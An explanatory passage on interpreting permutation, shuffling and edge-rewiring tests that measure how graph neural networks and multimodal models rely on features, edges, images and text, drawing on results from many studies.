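High variance can inflate a feature's score only if the feature has some relation to the labels, the graph or the other features, or if the network has memorised particular nodes. If a feature is pure noise, independent from node to node and unrelated to anything else, shuffling it produces noise of the same kind, so without memorisation its expected score is zero at any variance.

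### Permutation, matched noise and masking compared

Navarro and colleagues compared permutation with matched Gaussian noise and with what they call masking, setting every value to zero. They scored all features with each method, kept the top 2% (5% for PubMed, Photo and Computers), and trained a new network on those alone. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Data set | All features | Permutation | Matched noise | Masking | Random choice |
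|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.8 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.1 | 39.8 |
| CiteSeer | 74.4 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 34.4 |
| PubMed | 88.9 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 70.7 |
| Photo | 94.0 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.0 |
| Computers | 90.6 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| Cornell | 74.6 | 69.7 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 56.7 |
| Texas | 82.7 | 73.0 | 68.7 | 64.9 | 58.5 |
| Wisconsin | 82.8 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 57.0 |

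The first three data sets are citation networks with strong homophily. Photo and Computers link Amazon products that customers often buy together. In those two data sets, even randomly chosen features come within about two points of the best method, so the data sets hardly distinguish between the three. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin link web pages from university computer science departments, and linked pages mostly belong to different classes.

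Permutation ranked first of the three on every data set. Its lead over matched noise was under one point on the first five and more than four points on the web-page data sets. Cornell and Texas have only 183 pages each, so a test set holds about 37 pages and each page counts for 2.7 points. The standard deviations between runs on these two range from 4 to 10 points. The consistent order across all eight data sets is better evidence than the gap on any one of them.

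Masking trails permutation most on Cornell and Texas, by 6.5 and 8.1 points. Navarro and colleagues explain this by variance. Where a node's neighbours mostly belong to other classes, averaging mixes their misleading values with the node's own useful one. Setting the feature to zero everywhere removes both, so the harm and the benefit partly offset each other, accuracy falls little, and the feature looks less important than it is. Permutation keeps the variance, and the misleading values with it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because matched noise also keeps the variance, and it did worse than masking on Wisconsin.

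The comparison tests how well the scores select features for a new network, not how accurately they describe the old one. A feature the old network relied on heavily may add little to the new network if other selected features carry the same information.

Permutation also did less well in a version of the experiment that removed features step by step during training. With 6.25% of the features left, the network for Photo reached 83.5% when features were selected by permutation score and 91.1% when they were selected by mutual information. Mutual information is a standard measure of how informative a feature is about the label, and it is calculated without the graph or the network. On Cora, permutation did better, with 82.5% against 78.2% for mutual information.

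### Shuffling within a class

None of these comparisons separates the relation between features and labels from the relation between features and edges. *Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates them by shuffling whole feature vectors only among nodes of the same class. In a citation network, a paper on neural networks might be given the words of another paper on neural networks, but never those of a paper on genetics. Its features remain as informative about its topic as before, and its citations still lead to the same topics. The shuffle breaks any further resemblance between linked papers, such as a shared subtopic.

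They raised the share of shuffled nodes from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point and trained a new network at each step. To keep the data splits separate, they never swapped features between training, validation and test nodes. They also ran two controls on the shuffled graphs, an ordinary neural network that ignores the edges and label propagation, which ignores the features and spreads known labels along the edges. The accuracy of both stayed the same, as it should if the shuffle preserves how the features and the edges each relate to the labels.

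The graph neural networks became more accurate as more nodes were shuffled on all 12 data sets with strong class homophily. Accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on average and by 10 on Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora. Lee and colleagues mainly used GCNII, but found similar trends with several other network designs.

A within-class shuffle can raise accuracy by breaking the correlation between neighbours' noise. In the worked example, each neighbour's noise was independent, so the shuffle would change nothing. Suppose instead that all nine neighbours share half of their noise variance, as papers on the same subtopic might. Averaging can't cancel the shared part, so the noise in the average has a variance of 0.56 instead of 0.11, and the average has the right sign only 91% of the time. A within-class shuffle makes the neighbours' noise independent, which raises accuracy to 99.9%.

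Lee and colleagues prove a related result for a family of random graphs with two classes. After one step of averaging, the error is lowest when features and edges are related only through class, and it rises when linked nodes resemble each other either more or less than expected by chance. To measure the resemblance that class doesn't explain in real graphs, they subtract the class average from each node's features, then compare the node's distance to its neighbours with its distance to nodes in general. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average magnitude across 24 data sets was only 0.06, so even a weak relation can cost a network several points of accuracy.

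These tests retrain the network after the shuffle, but an analyst could also apply the same shuffle to a network that is already trained. A drop in accuracy would then suggest that the network relies on the finer match between features and edges. The shuffle requires the true label of every node, including the test nodes, so it works for analysis but can't improve predictions in practice.

The benefit depends on the neighbours being informative. On 11 of the 12 data sets with weak class homophily, GCNII improved little or not at all. On the other, Roman-Empire, its accuracy fell steadily as the shuffled share rose. That graph is an unusually long chain, with 22,662 nodes and 6,824 links between the two furthest apart, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this shape caused the decline.

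## How are graph edges randomised, and what must stay fixed?

An edge connects two nodes, so an analyst can't shuffle edges like a column of features. Moving an edge can change how many neighbours a node has, how many of those neighbours are linked to each other, and how far the node is from other nodes. Each method of randomising edges keeps some of these properties and changes others, and any fall in accuracy reflects the combined effect of the changes. All the methods preserve the relation between features and labels (see the earlier table of broken relations).

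| Edges after randomisation | What stays the same | What a node receives from its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nodes only | Nothing |
| Complete graph | Nodes only | An average of the whole graph, nearly the same for every node |
| Random, same count | Total number of edges | A random sample of nodes, of random size |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Total number of edges and each node's number of links | A random sample of the original size, weighted towards well-connected nodes |

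### From no edges to matched degrees

Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting*, describe a simple layer that handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours:

H = σ( XW₁ + ÂXW₂ )

X holds the node features, Â averages them over each node's neighbours, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. Without edges, the second term is zero, and the network processes each node alone with the same architecture and number of parameters. A different kind of model without a graph would be a worse control because it would differ in more than its edges. In a fixed-model test, though, removing the edges is a form of blanking, and the trained network may never have received a zero for that term.

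In a complete graph, a network that takes plain averages gives every node almost the same neighbour average, which reflects the data set as a whole but doesn't help distinguish one node from another. A network with attention weights neighbours by their features, so it can still give more weight to useful ones. Complete graphs can also arise unintentionally. Most of the graphs that Campagne and colleagues computed from data for 12 French regions linked all 132 ordered pairs, so networks that ignore edge weights were already using a complete graph.

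Placing the same number of edges at random keeps the graph as sparse as before but evens out the nodes' degrees (the number of links each has). If a graph has 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges and a few hubs with 200 links each, nearly every node will have between 2 and 20 links after random placement. This change in degrees can itself affect a model's accuracy, because averaging over more neighbours removes more noise and because a node's degree may predict its label.

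Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this problem, but it can miss some reliance on edges. Suppose the label is whether a node has more than 10 edges, and the network counts them. Its accuracy stays at 100% after rewiring, although it relies entirely on the edges. Rewiring tests reliance on which nodes are neighbours, whereas random placement also tests reliance on how many neighbours each node has.

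### The double edge swap

The standard way to rewire a graph without changing its degrees is the double edge swap:

1. Pick two edges at random, (a, b) and (c, d).
2. Propose to replace them with (a, d) and (c, b).
3. Reject the proposal if a new edge would link a node to itself or duplicate an existing edge. Some versions also reject swaps that would disconnect the graph.
4. Otherwise, make the replacement.
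5. Repeat many times.

If paper a cites b and paper c cites d, then after the swap a cites d and c cites b. Papers a and c still make the same number of citations, and b and d still receive the same number. In an undirected graph, the edge (c, d) is the same as (d, c), so the swap could instead produce the edges (a, c) and (b, d). The analyst picks one of the two options at random.

Rejected swaps should count as steps that leave the graph unchanged. A graph that allows many valid swaps is also reachable from many others, so a procedure that counts only successful swaps visits it too often. *Facets of Random Symmetric Edge Polytopes, Degree Sequences, and Clustering* (2022) counts rejected swaps this way, and *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) warns that how they are handled affects which graphs the procedure samples. The effect is probably small in large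 sparse graphs, because about 99% of proposed swaps succeed in the two largest graphs discussed below.

For directed graphs, double swaps can't always reach every graph with the same degrees. For example, reversing the cycle a→b→c→a preserves the degrees, but double swaps can't do this because every pair of edges shares a node, so every swap would link some node to itself. *Uniform sampling of undirected and directed graphs with a fixed degree* (2009) shows that the problem arises only if such a cycle appears in every graph with the given degrees. A triple swap, described in *Efficiently sampling the realizations of irregular, but linearly bounded bipartite and directed* (2017), handles these cases.

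There is no general proof of how many swaps are needed. According to *New classes of degree sequences with fast mixing swap Markov chain* (2016), mathematicians conjectured in 1999 that the number grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, and have proved this for certain classes, such as graphs whose nodes all have the same degree. *Fast generation of random connected graphs with prescribed degrees* reports experiments in which the number needed was on the order of the number of edges.

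Randomising the graph takes at least enough swaps to move nearly every edge. Each swap uses two edges, so after s swaps per edge, about e^(−2s) of the original edges have never moved. That is 14% after one swap per edge and 0.005% after five. Campagne and colleagues use 10 swaps per edge. The analyst can also check directly by counting how many original edges the rewired graph contains.

### What the swaps still change

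Edge swaps preserve each node's degree but little else. They break up clusters, in which a node's neighbours are also linked to each other, and they usually shorten paths by linking distant parts of the graph. They remove most reciprocal pairs, in which node A links to node B and B links back. They also destroy homophily, which is often the property under test.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, measured several of these changes in a graph of 166,700 fly neurons and 25.6 million connections. Five swaps per edge lowered the share of edges with a reverse partner from 29.9% to 0.5%. The average shortest path from sensory neurons to the network's output neurons fell from 2.55 steps to 1.38. The largest group of mutually reachable neurons still contained 99.2% of all neurons. Only 0.59% of the original edges remained,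 most of them presumably recreated by chance in later swaps.

Shorter paths let a network with several layers draw on more nodes for each prediction. In a graph of electricity customers, Campagne and colleagues found that rewiring increased the number of nodes within two steps from about 40 to 73, although each node kept the same number of direct neighbours. A two-layer network therefore uses nearly twice as many nodes per prediction on the rewired graph.

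### Does a brain's wiring beat rewired versions of itself?

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. Researchers have built artificial networks wired like real connectomes and compared them with networks wired like randomised graphs, known as nulls. In 2026, four such projects reported different conclusions, partly because they used different nulls.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used a network of 45,669 nodes from the fly visual system to detect the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman first compared it with a null network that had the same number of graph edges, placed at random. Both networks started from weights already trained on the real wiring. After five more training steps, the loss was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring, and average activity was 1.21 lower with the real wiring. When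 Dhiman instead trained both networks from the same random starting weights, the loss gap vanished and the activity gap shrank to 0.03. The remaining activity gap also disappeared when the null network matched the real wiring's node degrees.

Dhiman credits degree matching with removing the activity advantage, but on these figures the shared starting point had already removed 97% of it. The result is good evidence that weights adapted to one graph put any other graph at a disadvantage. It's weaker evidence that the wiring itself doesn't matter, because the rewiring left about 70% of the edges in place (0.17 swaps per edge) and the networks trained for only 5 or 10 steps.

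Cho and colleagues rewired almost every edge, trained a network from scratch on each graph, and found that the real wiring performed much better. On additions with sums up to 100, it averaged 92.8% accuracy against 67.9% for the rewired graphs, and its worst run (78.8%) beat their best (72.5%). When the task was matching descriptions to sequences of simulated leg sensations, the real wiring scored 71.4%, while 20 rewired graphs averaged 46.6% and none exceeded 58.9%.

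Something other than degree therefore helps on these tasks, but the test can't show what, because the swaps changed reciprocity, path lengths and clustering together. Cho and colleagues propose null models that also preserve reciprocity, communities or the paths from sensory neurons.

The evidence is less clear for the fly's compass, a circuit of a few hundred neurons that tracks the animal's heading. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) reports an earlier study by Yad that trained networks on the real wiring and on two kinds of randomised wiring. The real wiring held a heading more accurately than 29 of 30 randomly rewired networks (p = 0.065), but more accurately than only 24 of 30 degree-matched ones (p = 0.23).

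Yad and Nabila's new experiments also show why a fixed-model test would reveal little about this circuit. Changing all the weights of a trained network by 1% raised its error from below 1° to between 10° and 28°. When they moved trained networks onto another fly's wiring without retraining, the median error was 82–92°, close to the 90° expected from guessing. Rewiring a trained network would almost certainly ruin it, even if the new wiring could have worked just as well after training.

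Weighted edges raise another problem. When an analyst rewires a weighted graph, the weights also have to go somewhere, and their new placement can affect performance. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, separate the two effects in human connectomes. They keep the network's internal connections fixed and train only a linear output layer for each graph. The usual statistic is z, the number of standard deviations by which the real graph beats the average null. They split it as follows:

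z = (s̄ − μ)/σ + (s − s̄)/σ

Here s is the real graph's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the nulls' scores. The quantity s̄ is the real wiring's average score after its weights are reassigned by the same procedure used for the nulls. The first term measures the effect of the wiring, and the second measures the effect of weight placement. A single reassignment adds noise of about one z unit, so s̄ is averaged over at least 25.

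Across 200 adults, z was 0.98 against a null that preserved each node's degree, and wiring accounted for 0.70 of this. Weight placement accounted for the rest, or 28% of the apparent effect. Its share was 56% with a null that also kept each node's total connection strength nearly unchanged, and 75% with one that put the largest weights between the strongest nodes. The wiring effect ranged from 0.70 to 2.63 across the three nulls.

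In 524 newborns, the wiring effect against the degree-preserving null was larger, at 2.28. This benefit isn't specific to brain wiring, though. An artificial small-world graph, which combines tight local clusters with a few long-range links, did as well or better when matched to the newborn connectomes in size, weights and node strengths.

### How much of the gain from edges survives rewiring?

A null can also show how much of a graph's benefit depends on having the right neighbours. Campagne and colleagues forecast electricity use on 500 UK feeders (local supply lines) and for 319 individual customers in a public data set. They linked each series to the five most similar ones and trained separate networks with the real edges, rewired edges and no edges. The gain from edges is the fall in error relative to the network without edges, in units of the training data's standard deviation.

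| Data | Training window | Gain from edges | Loss from rewiring | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK feeders | 30 hours | 0.0069 | 0.0036 | 52% |
| UK feeders | 10 days | 0.0191 | 0.0178 | 93% |
| Customers | 11 days | 0.0033 | 0.0046 | More than all |
| Customers | 60 days | 0.0002 | −0.0082 | Rewired graph did better |

The gains are small compared with total errors of about 0.8 to 0.9 for the feeders and 0.28 for the customers. The customer gain isn't distinguishable from zero once variation between training runs is included, so only the feeder percentages mean much.

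Even the 52% is unreliable, because it rests on one rewired graph for each of three training runs. Campagne and colleagues also drew ten new rewirings for the 30-hour window, which removed 116% of the gain on average, ranging from 53% to 188%. Seven of the ten performed worse than using no edges. The real graph performed better than all ten, so it matters which neighbours a node has, but a single rewiring gives a poor estimate of how much.

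The share of the gain that arbitrary neighbours reproduce also depends on the model. Campagne and colleagues fitted a separate small network to each feeder and added the average of the neighbours' features as an input. Arbitrary neighbours reproduced 98% of the gain at 30 hours and 71% at 10 days. Most of the gain came from having an average of other feeders, whichever they were, perhaps because any group of feeders reflects the general level of demand.

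The original graph counted a link twice when two feeders were each among the other's five nearest, while the rewired graphs counted every link once. Campagne and colleagues therefore compared the rewired graphs with a version of the original graph that also counted each link once. Otherwise, double counting would have made the apparent gain from edges at 30 hours 0.0086 instead of 0.0069.

### Using edges without needing them

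A model can use the edges it receives and still do better without any. In *GraphPass*, Saglain (2026) trained networks to choose one of five optimisation sequences for a computer program. Each node is a block of instructions, and each edge is a possible jump from one block to another. The 5,000 programs are synthetic and come from five families, each with its own correct sequence, so the task amounts to recognising the family. Saglain averages the results for each condition over several training seeds, which implies that the networks were retrained on each kind of graph. The table gives accuracy in percent.

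| Network | True edges | No edges | Random edges, same count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92.2 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 93.1 | 87.0 | 89.5 |

The GCN is most accurate with no edges at all, whereas the attention network loses six points without them. An analyst who tested only random edges would miss this difference and conclude that both networks depend on the program's structure. The GCN has to average over each node's neighbours, which seems to blur features that are more useful separately.

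The attention network also does better with random edges than with none. A random edge still joins two blocks of the same program, so it may carry information about the program's family. The condition without edges also retains some edge information, because three of the eight node features, including the number of blocks that can come next, are computed from the edges, and Saglain left them unchanged in every condition.

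### Wrong neighbours and missing ones

Text-based graphs show a similar difference between misleading and absent structure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as Graph Kernel*, built a language model that classifies a scientific paper from its own text and compressed summaries of its neighbours' texts. On Citeseer, they compared four conditions:

| Neighbours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True | 74.83% |
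| Swapped among nodes of the same subgraph | 74.41% |
| None | 74.35% |
| Taken from unrelated subgraphs | 73.11% |

Replacing true neighbours with unrelated ones lowers performance by 1.72 points, but true neighbours add only 0.48 points over having none. The other 1.24 points come from the harm done by wrong evidence, so treating the full drop as the value of the graph would overstate that value more than threefold.

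The conditions also differ in training. The no-neighbour result comes from a separate model fine-tuned on text alone, while Zhang and colleagues appear to have shuffled the neighbours given to a model that was already trained. They report the variation between shuffles but not between training runs, so the 0.48-point gain could be partly due to chance.

Swapping neighbours within a subgraph is a milder corruption, because papers in the same part of a citation network often share a topic. On Cora, the model scored 84.87% with true neighbours and 84.32% with swapped ones, against 82.65% for the text-only model. Swapping therefore preserved three quarters of the benefit of using neighbours on Cora, but only about an eighth on Citeseer.

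*Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Passigan, Zhu and Ning, 2025) reports a larger drop. Its network predicts how a drug changes gene activity in a cell, using a graph of drugs, proteins, diseases and biological processes. On drugs with unfamiliar chemical structures, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.708 with the measured values for the 50 most strongly expressed genes. Shuffling the edges lowered the correlation to 0.537, well below the 0.683 of a simple network with no graph.

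Passigan and colleagues conclude that the graph's relations are essential to the network's better performance on new drugs. But the drop of 0.171 is nearly seven times the 0.025 that the graph adds over the simple network. When the test drugs resembled the training drugs, the graph added almost nothing (0.694 compared with about 0.69).

They don't say whether they retrained the network after the shuffle, or whether the shuffle preserved node degrees and edge types. An unrestricted swap can create links that make no biological sense, such as a disease in the place of a drug's target protein. Swapping only edges of the same type prevents this. The missing details also make the low score hard to interpret. If a network is trained on real edges and then given false ones, it can easily score below a model with no graph. But Saglain's GCN scored below such a model even after training on random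 edges.

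## What do the tests show about models that combine images, text and other inputs?

Images and questions are easier to shuffle than edges, because each example has its own image and its own question. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) uses such shuffles to build a standard measure of how much a model relies on each modality, the field's usual term for a channel such as images, text or sound.

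### The perceptual score

Gat and colleagues start from the ordinary permutation score for a whole channel, measured as a fall in accuracy and averaged over five random replacements for each test example. They rescale it in two ways:

model-normalised score = (accuracy − permuted accuracy) / accuracy

task-normalised score = (accuracy − permuted accuracy) / (1 − majority accuracy)

Majority accuracy is the accuracy a classifier would get by always giving the most common answer in the training data. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90, its accuracy with permuted images is 0.60, and majority accuracy is 0.50. Dividing the 0.30 fall by the model's original accuracy of 0.90 gives 0.33, so the model loses a third of its correct answers. Dividing the fall by 0.50, the most that any model could gain over majority guessing, gives 0.60. Gat and colleagues recommend the first calculation for comparing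 models on one task and the second for comparing different tasks.

### Did more accurate models use the image less?

Gat and colleagues report that newer, more accurate models consistently relied less on images than their predecessors. Their main evidence comes from models that answer questions about photographs, tested on two benchmarks, VQAv2 and VQA-CP. In VQA-CP, the common answers differ between the training and test data, so a model that has memorised the common training answers should do badly. The table gives accuracy in percent.

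| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Images permuted | Fall | Fall / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | LMH | 52.2 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 0.48 |
| VQA-CP | RMFE | 54.2 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 0.45 |
| VQA-CP | CSS | 57.9 | 36.5 | 21.4 | 0.37 |
| VQAv2 | LMH | 54.3 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 0.49 |
| VQAv2 | BUTD | 63.1 | 34.4 | 28.7 | 0.46 |
| VQAv2 | BAN | 65.7 | 35.1 | 30.6 | 0.47 |
| VQAv2 | LXMERT | 69.0 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 0.47 |

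The last column is calculated from the accuracies. For LMH and RMFE on VQA-CP, Gat and colleagues report 0.45 and 0.47, which don't match their other figures.

The trend appears in the three VQA-CP models. On VQAv2, the more accurate models lost more accuracy when the images were permuted, but all the models lost about the same share of their accuracy. On a video task, the more accurate of two models also relied more on the video. The evidence therefore supports the trend on only one benchmark, and mostly for one model, CSS.

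On yes/no questions, CSS was right 83.1% of the time with the correct image and 82.5% with a random one. Gat and colleagues looked for the cause among the questions with the lowest image scores. All 1,388 test questions beginning with "do" have the answer "yes", but only 44% of such questions did in the original training data. CSS adds artificial training examples that raise this share to 50%, and it answered "yes" to 99% of these test questions. LMH, trained without the added examples, answered "yes" to 42%. Gat and colleagues then trained LMH on the samples from CSS, but with unaltered images and questions. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to that of CSS. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from a change in how often each answer occurred during training.

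### Ignoring the image or not needing it

A low image score can mean that the model ignores images, or that it can answer the questions without them. SocialIQ is an example of the second case. In this benchmark, a model receives a short video, a question and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. Gat and colleagues tested two models on it. For the better one, permuting the videos lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while permuting the proposed answers lowered it by 10.3 points, to the level of always guessing the more common label.

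A new classifier trained on the proposed answers alone reached 68.7%, slightly above the 67.4% of the model with all three inputs. A ready-made tool that detects positive and negative wording reached 66.7% without any training on the task, because correct answers in SocialIQ tend to be positive. Training on such data does little to make a model learn from the video.

Even a model that uses images perfectly can have a low score. Suppose the text settles 80 out of 100 yes/no questions, and the other 20 depend on the image. Permuting the images lowers a perfect model's overall accuracy from 100% to 90%, a score of only 10 points, but lowers its accuracy on the 20 image-dependent questions from 100% to 50%. Scoring those questions separately would distinguish this model from one that never uses the image.

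How much a model relies on one channel can also depend on the quality of another. Gat and colleagues tested a model that counts the people in a crowd from a photograph and a sound recording. Permuting the sound raised the model's average percentage error by 3.8 points with sharp photographs and by 9.9 points with poor ones.

### How many benchmarks need both inputs?

Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, used permutation to examine 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They paired each question with a random image, paired each image with a random question, and replaced both to get a baseline. They took a majority vote among three versions of Cambrian-1, an open vision-language model, to reduce the influence of any single model.

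Only four benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) mainly required both inputs. On the others, one intact input was often enough to beat the baseline by a wide margin. With the right question and the wrong image, accuracy was above the baseline by 35 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 on GQA (visual reasoning) and 11 on MMMU (college-level problems). A wrong image can mislead the model, so these figures may understate how well it can do from the text alone.

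On MMBench, pairing the right image with the wrong question still gave a score 41 points above the baseline. In the examples Madaan and colleagues show, the answer options stay in place when the question is swapped, so a model can often succeed from the image and options. If the picture shows a bus and only one option mentions a bus, the model hardly needs the question. POPE avoids this by asking several questions about each image, some with the answer "yes" and some with the answer "no", so neither the image nor the question is enough by itself.

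These shortcuts persisted in larger and newer models. On MMMU, the largest Cambrian model was more accurate than the smaller ones both with the two inputs intact and with either input alone. Qwen3-VL, a model from late 2025, beat Cambrian on MMBench by about ten points, but its accuracy with the wrong question was also considerably higher. Madaan and colleagues ask whether such gains reflect better reasoning across inputs or better use of shortcuts. The test can't distinguish between the two, because a model that recognises objects better will also match them to the options better.

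Averages over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between groups of questions. The model needed both inputs on COCO overall, but it answered many of the questions about the relative location of objects from the text alone. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the text alone accounted for most of the accuracy on questions for grades 10 to 12.

### Medical images with the wrong report

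In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested how six open vision-language models respond when image and text contradict each other. The models had to decide whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, using 10,000 X-rays with radiology reports, and whether a patient had glaucoma, using 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes. The researchers then replaced either the image or the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and kept the original diagnosis as the right answer.

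On the chest X-rays, replacing the report turned a right answer into a wrong one in more than 75% of cases for Qwen2-VL and more than 60% for LLaVA 1.5. Replacing the image had little effect. The two models trained on medical data, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, were also susceptible, though LLaVA-Med less so. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, replacing the text reversed the usual relation between confidence and accuracy, so more confident predictions were more often wrong.

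Opposite-class replacement is harsher than permutation, so these rates aren't comparable with permutation scores. They show which input the model follows when the two conflict. Following the report is also sensible for a model that reads X-rays badly, since a radiology report is a specialist's reading of the same image. A further test suggests that the models do read X-rays badly. Many still performed reasonably without the image, but their performance fell severely without the text. In practice, a report filed under the wrong patient could lead to a confident misdiagnosis even when the image is clear.

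### Shapley values for video, audio and text

A permutation score measures a channel's effect only while all the others are intact. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, covers every combination of intact and corrupted channels. It is the average gain in accuracy from restoring one channel, taken over all orders in which the analyst could restore the channels.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* reports both measures for ten models that accept video, audio and text. Its 255 questions cover 27 subjects, such as a barking dog. People recognised the subject from any single input 93–95% of the time. Each question has five options, including abstaining. The table gives average accuracy on computer-generated video and audio when all other inputs are replaced by material about a different subject.

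| Intact inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video, audio and text | 90.0% |
| Video and text | 89.3% |
| Audio and text | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% |
| Text | 79.6% |
| Video | 68.7% |
| Audio | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

Replacing only the text lowers the score by 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for only the video and 0.7 for only the audio. The models often give the answer suggested by false text even when the video and audio both support the right one. The benchmark's text descriptions may also carry richer information than the other inputs, a limitation noted in the paper.

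With three channels, the Shapley value gives a weight of 1/3 to the gain when neither of the other two is intact, 1/3 to the gain when both are, and 1/6 to each gain when only one is. For text, this gives

(79.6 − 52.6)/3 + (89.3 − 68.7)/6 + (83.9 − 36.4)/6 + (90.0 − 70.5)/3 = 26.9 points

The same calculation gives 14.7 points for video and −4.2 for audio. Unlike permutation scores, the three values add up to the total gain from having all three inputs intact rather than none, which is 37.4 points here.

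The paper finds negative audio values in seven of the ten models and concludes that audio harms them. This conclusion depends on how the benchmark scores the last row of the table, where all three inputs are false. Abstaining is the right answer in about 98% of those cases, so the 52.6% score mostly reflects how often the models abstain. The first step in the audio calculation, from 52.6% to 36.4%, therefore compares two different tasks, because the factual answer is almost always right when audio is intact. Replacing the 52.6% with a baseline of 20%, the expected score from guessing among five options, would make the audio value +6.7 points, and the value stays positive for any baseline below 40%.

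Results for individual models support this explanation. VideoLLaMA2 rarely abstains, scores 16% when all inputs are false, and has an audio value of +14 points. Gemini 2.0 scores 82% in that condition and has an audio value of −24 points.

The results also depend on the answer format. When two Qwen models had to answer in their own words, replacing the text still did more harm than replacing either of the other two inputs. But when only the text was left intact, accuracy was now just 1–4%, lower than when only one of the other inputs was left intact.

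### Misinformation, where images matter more

Text doesn't dominate in every task. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained 675 classifiers to detect misinformation in pairs of images and text. They used every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of merging the encoders' outputs, three simple classifiers and three data sets. An encoder is a network that turns an image or text into a list of numbers. They then removed one input at a time without retraining.

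Removing the image lowered accuracy by 16.9 points on average, and removing the text lowered it by 5.8. The image mattered more in 82% of the comparisons. The gap was widest on MiRAGeNews, a collection of AI-generated news, where accuracy fell by 26.6 points without the image and 8.5 without the text. It was narrowest on MMFakeBench, which draws on mixed sources, where the drops were 10.0 and 5.3 points, respectively.

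Some of this loss may come from the method of removal, which Sharma and Patil don't specify. Without the image, one of their MiRAGeNews classifiers fell from 91.6% to 61.9% accuracy, but it still scored a random fake item above a random genuine one 83% of the time. A classifier that ranks items this well can usually reach about 75% accuracy with a well-placed cut-off between "fake" and "genuine". Removing the image therefore seems to have pushed many scores across the cut-off, as well as taking away evidence.

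### Robots with changed instructions

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy trained on the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When the researchers replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements. It also reached for the usual spot after they had taken the salad dressing away. The policy seems to have learned to make a particular movement whenever it is given images of that scene. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, a policy can learn the right movement without learning what the words mean.

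Other policies do respond to the instruction but don't follow it. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), changing the instruction altered the predicted movements, and random sentences generally altered them the most. The policies still failed to pursue the newly named target, even though the researchers could identify it from the policies' internal signals. A large change in output is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

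*EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) studies a robot that steers an endoscope. The researchers changed the robot's instruction while keeping the image, the robot's state and the policy's random noise fixed. An empty instruction shifted the predicted movements by 19 to 51 command units, depending on the task, and a string of scrambled words shifted them by 13 to 39. In separate physical trials, the researchers checked whether the robot found the target it was asked to find.

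### Do accuracy scores confuse reliance with skill?

A common objection to the perceptual score is that it depends on how good the model is, as Gat and colleagues' own simulation illustrates. In one version, the label depends on whether the product of two inputs is positive. A neural network learned this rule perfectly, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 50% when they permuted either input. A linear model can't represent a product, so its accuracy was 48% before permutation and changed by only one or two points after it. The linear model's predictions may still have depended heavily on both inputs, but when accuracy is already near chance, changing the predictions this way leaves it about the same.

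Gat and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy by the model's original accuracy to remove the effect of skill, but this only partly works. Suppose permuting the images lowers two models' accuracies from 0.90 and 0.60 to the majority accuracy of 0.50. Both models have lost their entire advantage over guessing, yet their model-normalised scores are 0.44 and 0.17. Dividing by that advantage (0.40 and 0.10) would give both a score of 1, although the result would be unstable for a model that barely beats guessing.

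Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, propose measuring each channel's contribution without using accuracy. They estimate how much information a model's internal image and text signals carry about its output, and divide it into four parts: information found only in the image, only in the text, in both, and only in the combination of the two. A channel's contribution is its unique part divided by the sum of the two unique parts. On two standard question-answering benchmarks, text contributed 54–61% and images 39–46% in the four models they tested.

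This measure discards the shared and combined information that the method was designed to separate. If the output depends only on the combination, both unique parts are zero and the ratio is undefined. In one of the paper's own checks, replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered its contribution only from 57% to 52%, and jumbling the word order raised it to 61%. The 52% is hard to interpret as use of the text's meaning.

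Another response is to measure the change in the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Which Modality Decides?* generates an altered image and an altered text that together change the predicted class. It then calculates the model's support for the original prediction, v, for all four combinations of original and altered inputs:

image effect = v(original image, altered text) − v(both altered)

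text effect = v(altered image, original text) − v(both altered)

interaction = v(both original) − v(both altered) − image effect − text effect

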